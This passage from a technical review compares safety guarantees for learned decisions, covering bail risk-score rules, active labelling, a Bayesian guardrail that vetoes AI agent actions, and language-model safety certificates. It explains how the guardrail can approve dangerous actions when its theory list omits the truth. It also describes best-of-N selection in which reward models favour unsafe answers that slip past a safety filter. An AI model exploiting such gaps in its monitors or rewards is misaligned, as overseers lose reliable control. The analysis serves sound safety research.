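| 6 | 90% | 81–99% | 11 |

The range widens as the score gets further from three points, the highest score at which anyone went without a flag. If a violent crime has 20 times the weight of a flag, the safe rule stops flagging people with four points but still flags those with five or six. The oracle would remove every flag if flags had no effect on crime, and the gap would then be the total weight of the flags at five and six points.

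With a limit of 1 percentage point per extra point of score, the safe rule would match the oracle. With a limit of 6, it would keep the existing rule unchanged. *Supplemental Appendix to “Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation”* gives the general result:

gap ≤ u × width

Here u is the value of a good outcome. The width is the difference between the highest and lowest average outcomes that the plausible models allow, counting only people whom the oracle would treat differently from the existing rule.

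In a finite sample, the observed shares are uncertain too. The method puts a confidence interval around each one and keeps every model that fits the intervals. Higher confidence requires wider intervals, so more models fit and the worst case gets worse. If the intervals extended 2 percentage points either side, the share of unflagged four-point people who avoid violent crime could be as low as 85%. Removing their flags would then be safe only if a violent crime were less than 20 times as harmful as a flag, whereas the limit was previously 33 times.

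The guarantee is also weaker in a finite sample, because it allows the new rule to be worse than the old one by an amount that typically shrinks like 1/√n. For two possible actions, 1,891 cases and δ = 0.05, one part of that allowance alone is 0.48 times the largest utility at stake. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about a rule learned from a sample of that size.

The appendix also reports simulations with 500 to 2,000 cases. The safe rule improved on the existing one on average at every setting, and its gap shrank as the sample grew, but not to zero. A standard method that fitted a curve to the observed outcomes and treated its extrapolation as correct did much worse than the existing rule. The safe method set its smoothness limit to the largest jump between neighbouring observed scores, multiplied by ½, 1 or 2. This is a reasonable guess, but observed scores can't show how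 outcomes vary where there are no observations.

### What changed in Dane County

An earlier draft, *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021, revised February 2022), includes a worked example in which the safe rule improved utility by 2.5% and the oracle by 4.2%. With the assumption, the safe rule therefore achieved about 60% of the oracle's improvement, although the data contained no direct evidence about the new decisions.

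The draft then applies the method to 1,891 cases from a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw the assessment in only some cases. When the analysis gave violent crime a fairly low weight relative to a flag, the safe threshold rose from four points to six, which would remove 95% of flags. The method kept the existing threshold when violent crime had a high weight.

The experiment gives this change some support. According to the appendix, showing judges the assessment made little difference for people who scored four. For people who scored five, it raised the share given cash bail by over 30 percentage points without a meaningful change in violent crime. For those who scored six, violent crime fell. But the experiment's comparison group was judges who saw no assessment, and no judge saw an assessment that left someone with a score of five unflagged, so the new threshold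 still relies on the assumption.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also let the method change how many points each risk factor is worth. It found safe changes to the rule when they assumed that each factor contributes separately to the effect of a flag. When they allowed pairs of factors to interact and treated a violent crime as worse than a flag, it found none at any reasonable confidence level.

A statistical test found no evidence of interactions among unflagged people (p = 0.75) and weak evidence among flagged people (p = 0.067). It covered only combinations of factors that occur in the data, so it could not check the interactions that matter most for extrapolation. The choice of what to penalize mattered just as much. When the objective penalized cash bail instead of the flag itself, the method found no safe improvement unless it ignored sampling error entirely.

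### Choosing which labels to buy

*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) lets the learner choose which options to measure. Each measurement gives noisy readings of an option's value and of each quantity that has a safety limit. The learner assumes that all of these are weighted sums of known features, so measuring one option also gives information about others. With probability at least 1 − δ, the option it returns must be worth at most ε less than the best safe option and exceed no limit by more than ε.

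The paper uses "gap" for two properties of an option. Its optimality gap is how much less it is worth than the best safe option, and its safety gap is how far it lies below the limit. The upper bound on the number of measurements has a term for each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, an option z contributes

```
safety term:       V(z)     / ( |safety gap| + excess + shortfall + ε )²
optimality term:   V(z, z*) / (                excess + shortfall + ε )²
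```

V(z) reflects how imprecisely the chosen measurements estimate z's safety, and V(z, z*) reflects how imprecisely they compare z with the best safe option, z*. The excess is the amount by which z breaks a limit. The shortfall is how much less z is worth than the best option whose safety the learner can already establish. Negative values of either count as zero. The option with the largest contribution determines each term, and the learner spreads its measurements to make that contribution small.

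The learner can therefore reject an option for whichever reason is easier to prove. Suppose the best option is safe by 0.5. Option B is worth 0.01 less than the best option and breaks the safety limit by 0.5, while option C is worth 0.5 less and breaks the limit by 0.01. Showing that the best option is safe, that B is unsafe and that C is worth less each takes on the order of 1/0.5² = 4 measurements. Showing that B is worth less or that C is unsafe would take on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000.

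Simulations compared the BESIDE algorithm with a simpler method that first estimates every option's safety and then looks for the best safe one. All options were safe, but the most valuable one was hard to certify. With 100 options, BESIDE needed about half as many measurements as the simpler method. The tolerance ε was 0.5, which limited how many measurements the simpler method could waste on close cases.

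Measurements that are good for comparing values can be poor for checking safety. In one of the paper's examples, the learner can measure two features. Value depends only on the first and safety only on the second, but the learner isn't given this information. Two options differ by 0.5 in the first feature and by a tiny amount in the second, and the tiny difference makes one of them unsafe. A learner designed only to compare the options' values measures mostly the first feature. If the tiny difference is 0.01, it uses about 2% of its measurements on the second feature, where BESIDE would use roughly half. It therefore needs about 25 times as many measurements as BESIDE to detect the danger, and about 250 times as many if the difference is 0.001.

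Camilleri and colleagues tested a practical version on two public datasets. One task was to predict which of 48,842 people earned over $50,000 a year, with a limit on the false discovery rate, the share of positive predictions that are wrong. A learner that chose which people's labels to reveal needed about half as many labels to reach a given false discovery rate as one that chose people at random. The reduction was similar in the other task, predicting credit risk. If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, doubling the effective sample this way reduces it by about 30%.

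The practical version has no proof of its own, and the experiments report average error rates, not how often a classifier broke its limit. BESIDE may also exceed a limit by ε. Users who can't accept that could lower the limit by ε beforehand, but the theorem would then compare the result with an oracle under the lower limit. In cases like Rigollet and Tong's, that oracle could perform much worse than one under the original limit, even if ε is small.

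Finally, the learner is allowed to measure unsafe options as freely as safe ones. That is harmless when a measurement means looking up a label, but not when it means treating a patient or running Saligrama's device at full power. Chosen labels are also not a random sample, so a hospital that sent only the most puzzling X-rays for laboratory tests couldn't use the results in an ordinary safety test. It would have to correct for this selection, as BESIDE does, or collect a separate random sample for the safety test.

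### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that vetoes an AI agent's action if the chance of harm may be too high. The guardrail starts from a list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for future observations and for harm after any action. The designer gives each theory a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates as data arrive.

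The guardrail ranks the theories by their updated probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share r of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The most cautious theory it keeps then sets the estimate of harm:

Pr( harm, under the true theory ) ≤ max over kept theories of Pr( harm, under that theory )

If the true theory has prior probability p, and r is less than δ × p, this inequality holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because evidence rarely lowers a true theory's probability by much. The chance that its updated probability ever falls below δ × p is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, the guardrail keeps the true theory, so the most cautious kept theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

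Unlike most of the guarantees in earlier sections, the bound doesn't require the data to be a random sample, so it can cover an agent whose own actions determine what it sees. Eliminating false theories also takes little evidence, if the agent can collect it safely. With N equally probable theories, eliminating one takes roughly ln(N/δ) nats in favour of the true theory. For δ = 0.05, that is about 10 nats for a thousand theories and 17 for a million. However, Saligrama's overheating device could safely supply only one nat.

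### How many safe actions the guardrail rejects

The experiment uses a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options. Each option has a random selection from ten possible features, which the agent can see. A hidden list determines which features are worth one point each, and noise with standard deviation 1 changes the reward. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends. There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, and the agent initially considers them equally likely.

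We can calculate how the guardrail behaves at the first choice, when r is small enough for the guarantee to apply. The published settings put the explosion threshold at about 4.1 points. Since the agent has no data yet, the guardrail keeps all 1,024 theories, including the one in which every feature is worth a point. With a 10% limit on the chance of harm, it allows only options with at most two features, which are about 5% of all options. A guardrail given the hidden list would allow 53%. The cautious guardrail therefore rejects about 90% of the safe options, and in 57% of games it rejects all ten options, which ends the game at once.

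Bengio and colleagues found that, over 10,000 simulated games, the guardrail rejected almost everything when r was near zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. With r near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that averages the chance of harm over all theories. But any r above 1/1,024 carries no guarantee in this game. For large r, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

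The limit also applies to each action separately. Even the guardrail with access to the hidden list allowed many explosions at a limit of 10%. If every action had exactly that risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 actions, the maximum allowed, would be 93%.

In this game, more data should make the guardrail less cautious, provided the guardrail allows enough actions to produce that data. In other settings, more data may not have this effect, because two theories can predict exactly the same observations but differ on which actions are harmful. No amount of data then eliminates the more cautious theory. The paper lists this as an open problem and suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

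### If the true theory is missing

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a 2026 critique submitted to the forum LessWrong, focuses on the condition that the true theory has nonzero prior probability. It argues that the bound guarantees nothing if the list of theories omits the true one. It adds that checking the list would require knowing that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to establish. LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text written by language models, but its argument can be checked against the paper it criticizes, which states the same condition.

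The danger arises in the exploding game if one feature is worth three points instead of one. An option with that feature and one other valuable feature then has an average reward of 4 and causes an explosion 45% of the time. Under every theory on the list, its average reward is 2 or less, so the guardrail estimates the chance of harm at under 2% and approves the option, however much data it has.

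The critique's claim that nothing replaces the lost guarantee is too strong. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, belief concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But "closest" here means best at predicting observations overall, and a theory can predict well overall while being badly wrong about a rare disaster.

The charge of circularity is also only partly right, because the guardrail can be safe without a perfect theory of the world. It only needs to keep one theory that is at least as pessimistic as the truth about each proposed action. A designer could achieve this more easily by adding pessimistic theories, but the guardrail would then allow fewer options at first. If the list allowed each feature to be worth anything from zero to three points, it would cover the case above, but with the same 10% limit the guardrail would at first allow only options with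 no features, about one in a thousand. The designer faces the same tradeoff with the smoothness limit for risk scores, where a looser assumption is more likely to be true but leaves a larger gap.

### What each remedy gains and risks

| Remedy | Main assumption | Effect on the gap | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from a fixed rule | The true outcome model is in the plausible set | Secured about 60% of the possible improvement in one example, and none in Dane County when risk factors could interact | The new rule may be worse than the existing one |
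| Choosing labels | Value and safety are weighted sums of known features | About half as many labels for the same error rate | The learner may be confident in an unsafe option |
| Bayesian harm bound | The true theory has a prior probability above r/δ | No reduction shown; rejects about 90% of safe options at the first choice in the game | The guardrail may approve very dangerous actions |

Choosing labels is the least risky of these when the task is to classify a fixed pool of cases. Camilleri and colleagues treat each case as a separate feature, so the weighted sum is exact and assumes nothing about how the cases are related. But choosing labels saves data only where the learner can get the labels it chooses. For example, no choice of past cases would show what happens to four-point people without a flag.

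The other two remedies apply where labels are unavailable, so a false assumption is hard to detect. New data can show that a model predicts badly in familiar situations, but the guarantee depends on the model's predictions for actions nobody has tried.

A small experiment could replace part of the assumption in the flag example. A court could withhold the flag from randomly chosen four-point people and record how many commit violent crimes. If 90% avoided violent crime, about 270 people would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the true share is at least 87%. The smoothness assumption gave the same lower limit, but the experiment's limit would hold even if outcomes changed abruptly at four points. However, if the flag does prevent violence, withholding it would put the public at risk.

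## How the gap can be measured for language models

Courts can record whether a released person commits a violent crime, but nobody has a comparable record for most of what a language model writes. Calculating a safe oracle for open-ended text would require knowing how often users ask each question and how helpful and harmful every possible answer would be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible 100-word answers, and people often disagree about the few they do rate. Researchers therefore compare their systems with a substitute for the oracle, and their choice of substitute affects the gap they measure.

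### Substitutes for the oracle

A researcher who uses a synthetic distribution specifies the whole population and can calculate the oracle's performance exactly, as in the malware example, but also decides how hard the problem is. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) simulates a program that draws thousands of answers, filters out those that look unsafe and returns the one with the highest reward score. The program returned an unsafe answer 99.96% of the time when the scores of unsafe answers were five times as noisy as those of safe ones, and never when both were equally noisy.

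Researchers can also approximate the oracle by using a labelled sample much larger than the algorithm's to pick the best safe model or threshold in hindsight. Chance variation in the sample makes this choice look better than the true oracle, which exaggerates the gap, but more labels reduce this bias. The choice is also limited to models and scores that already exist, which makes the gap look smaller however many labels there are.

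The most common substitute is a judge, usually a language model, whose verdicts count as the truth. Suppose every answer contains ten true claims and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of them. About 9.6% of answers then appear to contain a false claim, so a system that must keep this figure below 5% has to delete correct text. A judge that misses real errors makes the system seem to meet its limit when it is deleting too little. This is a particular risk when the judge and the system are the same model and miss the same errors.

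### A certificate for a learned score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the Seldonian test to the verdicts of a learned judge. Its method, HC-RLHF, starts from people's choices between pairs of answers. One set of choices trains a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and another trains a cost model, which scores harmfulness. The cost model C assumes that

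Pr( people call answer y more harmful than answer z ) = 1 / (1 + e^(C(z) − C(y)))

HC-RLHF then trains the language model to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost below a limit τ by a margin. Finally, it runs the usual t-test on the costs of the model's answers to held-out prompts, and returns the model only if their average cost plus the safety margin is at most τ.

The certificate covers the cost model's average score, which can differ from actual harm. The cost model may be wrong about some answers. Its zero point is also arbitrary, because the formula depends only on differences between costs. Subtracting 5 from every cost would fit people's choices equally well, but could turn a failure at τ = 0 into a pass. HC-RLHF leaves out the extra training terms that Safe RLHF, the method it builds on, uses to push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. The average can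 also be low despite a rare disaster. For example, 99 answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 50 average −0.49, which is within a limit of zero.

GPT-4 compared how two versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one trained with each method, answered 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, with 15 ties. It judged HC-RLHF's answer more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, with 25 ties, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

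When both answers counted as safe, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's answer higher than the earlier method's in 70% of cases for Llama and 92% for a Qwen model. This is surprising because HC-RLHF trained under a stricter limit with the same reward and cost models, so its average reward could not have been higher if both methods had found the best model their limits allowed. The earlier method probably lost more reward through imperfect training than HC-RLHF lost through its safety margin.

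In a separate experiment with δ = 0.1, none of 30 training runs broke the limit. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, and the runs resampled a single dataset. The experiment used a large held-out set in place of the distribution and the cost model in place of the ground truth, so it could not detect the cost model's errors. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show how often HC-RLHF returns nothing when data are scarce. None of these experiments included a safe oracle, so they did not measure the gap.

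### Choosing the best of many answers

Wachi and colleagues simulated a program that uses constrained best-of-N selection. It draws N answers from a language model, discards those that a safety model scores below a threshold b, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. The corresponding oracle would pick the truly safe answer with the highest true reward.

Wachi and colleagues bound the reward lost relative to this oracle, though only for a cautious variant that limits how strongly it favours high-scoring answers:

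```
reward lost ≤ (β/2) × (C₁ − 1)
            + reward-model error × ( √C₁ + √(1 + range/β) )
            + safety-model error × √C₂ × r_max / (1 − b)
```

Here β sets how cautious the variant is, "range" is the spread of reward scores it allows, and r_max is the largest possible true reward. The errors are root-mean-square averages. C₁ and C₂ measure coverage, which is how many times more probable, on average, the oracle makes its answers than the original language model does. C₂ includes all answers, while C₁ includes only those that pass the filter.

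The bound identifies sources of loss, but it is too large to measure the loss in practice. With b = 0.95, as in the experiments, and a safety-model error of 0.01, the last term exceeds the largest possible reward once C₂ is above 25. C₂ is that large if the oracle always gives an answer that the language model gives less than 4% of the time, and almost any particular paragraph is far rarer than that. The bound also takes the errors of the two learned models as given, so it doesn't show how much they would shrink with more training data. It counts the reward of unsafe answers in the program's favour, so the rate of unsafe answers has to be measured separately.

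To measure that rate, Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts. They filtered the answers with one safety classifier, Llama Guard, and used another, from the HarmBench project, as a working measure of safety, without assuming it was always right.

| Reward model | Unsafe choices, N = 1 | Unsafe choices, N = 256 | No safe answer passed the filter, N = 256 | An unsafe answer outscored every safe one, N = 256 |
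|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

With N = 1 there is only one answer to choose, so the 9.1% is how often the second classifier rejects an answer that the first accepted. Some of these rejections may be false alarms. The table shows that drawing more answers can make the result more or less safe, depending on how the reward model ranks the unsafe answers that the first classifier misses. With Beaver, answer quality as judged by GPT-5 mini also fell as N grew, although the reward score kept rising. The extra draws required more computation but provided no new information about safety.

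### Comparing models with one another

Consensus sampling avoids the need for a judge by measuring risk relative to the safest models in a group. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model, calculates the probability that each of the k models would give it, and accepts it with probability

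(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

An answer that only one model is likely to give therefore rarely gets through. After R failed attempts, the algorithm abstains. The guarantee is

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

This holds for any definition of an unsafe answer, so nobody has to write one down. But the benchmark is much weaker than a safe oracle, because it ignores helpfulness and is only as safe as the models in the group. The accuracy cost appears as abstention:

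Pr( abstain ) = (1 − Z)^R

where Z adds up, over all possible answers, the average of the s smallest probabilities. Z is large when the models tend to give the same answers with similar probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts with three sources. Two, which they assumed to be safe, were the same ordinary image model, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in every image. The algorithm abstained on 37%, 23%, 10% and 0% of prompts as R rose from 1 to 4, and never returned an image with a hidden number. The third source gives almost no probability to ordinary images, so Z is about one half even though the safe sources are identical. The formula therefore predicts abstention rates of about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and the observed rates are consistent with these given the small sample.

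The gap would probably be far larger for text. Suppose two harmless models write 500-word answers, choosing between the same two options at every word. One model splits its choices 50/50 and the other 64/36. Their overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for every possible answer, is below 0.7%. With a hostile third model that never gives such answers, the algorithm would need more than 200 attempts to answer half the time. The guaranteed limit on its risk would then be over 200 times the average risk of the two safest models. Kalai and colleagues warn that even benign language models may overlap very little, and their experiments did not include text.

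### Correct claims removed to meet a target

The most direct measurements come from conformal factuality, which scores the separate claims in an answer and deletes the doubtful ones, as in the earlier experiment on medical questions. For each of n calibration questions, it records the highest score that any unsupported claim received. It then sorts these n scores from lowest to highest and uses the one with rank

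k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

as its threshold, deleting every new claim that scores lower. The guarantee is that, on average over calibration samples, at most a share α of answers will still contain an unsupported claim.

*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied this to two language models that look up Wikipedia passages before answering. It used 60 questions from each of three public collections and repeatedly split each set into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The table shows the estimated share of correct claims that the filter deleted, based on the published averages. The target is 1 − α.

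| Questions | Model | Claims supported before filtering | Correct claims deleted, 80% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-6 Luna | 88% | 6% | 34% | 74% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 12% | 34% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 28% | 58% | 87% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 36% | 63% | 87% |
| TriviaQA | GPT-6 Luna | 88% | 1% | 28% | 52% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 23% | 39% | 56% |

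A filter given the truth of each claim would delete no correct ones. Like the perfect-ordering bound for abstention, this assumes more information than a safe oracle has, so these percentages overstate the gap. Each language model also evaluated its own claims, which biases the results in an unknown direction.

An answer with no claims left counts as fully supported, so a filter can meet its target by deleting almost everything. Rehman and Yeh's *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports an earlier set of experiments in which only 9.7% of GPT-4o mini's answers to Natural Questions had any content left at the 95% target. That was a smaller share than at the 90% target, and the remaining answers were no more likely to be fully supported (72%, compared with 74% at the 90% target).

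The filter's scoring method may explain this. It multiplies how closely a passage matches the search query by how closely the claim matches the passage. The resulting score mostly measures whether the claim is on topic, and a claim with the wrong birth year can match a passage almost as well as one with the right year.

Other methods keep many more claims. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three filters on the same answers. On medical questions, all three met a 90% target overall, but they kept 2%, 31% and 50% of the claims. On biographies, they kept 1%, 11% and 25%. On a collection of expert questions, the third filter, which the paper introduced, kept only slightly more than the simplest one (15% compared with 13%). The third filter also had more information, because three large language models scored every claim,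 so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using the same information better.

Noh and colleagues also define an oracle that knows each claim's probability of being true. If claims are independent, it can keep the most probable ones as long as the product of their probabilities stays above the target. For example, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90 and a 90% target, it keeps the first three claims, because adding the fourth would lower the product from 0.94 to 0.85.

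Their theorem bounds the difference between the share of claims a learned filter keeps and the share the oracle keeps. The bound is small if the scores are accurate and few claims have a true probability near the threshold. It holds for a rule that checks each claim separately, but small errors build up when probabilities are multiplied. If six claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the product is 0.53, so the oracle keeps all six at a threshold of 0.5. If the scorer puts each at 89%, the product is 0.497 and the learned filter drops one, although no single probability is near 0.5. The theorem would allow a difference of less than 0.1% here, so it does not hold for the product rule.

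Using a larger model does not reliably improve scoring. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that larger Llama models scored biographical claims better, but larger Qwen models scored them worse. A small model trained to check whether a text supports a statement matched or beat the language models. At high factuality targets, every scorer lost most of its ability to keep true claims.

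Chen and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels and also tested the filter on answers unlike those used for calibration. When they replaced a quarter of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, the filter missed its target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration answers restored the guarantee, but the filter then removed every claim from many more answers.

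### Which part of the gap dominates

In these experiments, errors in the learned scores seem to reduce the share of claims kept more than the statistical safety margin does. Rehman and Yeh's results allow a rough check. With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, the threshold has rank 30, the highest available, so the filter's effective target is 30/31, or 96.8%. The 92.5% target uses rank 29. For GPT-6 Luna on HotpotQA, moving from rank 29 to rank 30 cut the share of claims kept from 49% to 24%. More calibration questions would therefore recover some of the loss at the 95% target.

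At the 90% target, the threshold has rank 28, which gives an effective target of 28/31, or 90.3%. Rounding therefore raises the target by only 0.3 percentage points, and an average guarantee needs no further margin. The filter still deleted 28% to 63% of correct claims, and more calibration questions would probably change that very little. Most of this loss comes from the score's inability to separate true claims from false ones. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) similarly states that a related method's guarantee holds however inaccurate the scorer is, but that the scorer affects how much text the filter removes. The language model matters too, because the quality of a filtered answer also depends on how many false claims the original contained, according to *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025).

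The final test in HC-RLHF also needs only a small margin, 0.026 standard deviations of the cost with 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.05. The margin during training is much wider because it depends on the small batch of answers used at each step. With 64 answers in a batch, the published formula gives about 0.9 standard deviations, over 30 times as much. A better training procedure might recover some of the reward lost to the wider margin without weakening the certificate.

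No study has separated the statistical part of the gap from the algorithmic part for language models. A scorer can rank claims badly because it had too few labels, because its training used them poorly, or because the available text doesn't show which claims are false. Chen and colleagues tested the last cause on mathematics problems, where a scorer with access to reference material kept more of the true claims than the same scorer without it. Missing information therefore explains part of the loss, but the result doesn't show how much of the rest comes from each of the other two causes. The claim-filtering studies also give no lower bound on the loss that holds for every algorithm.
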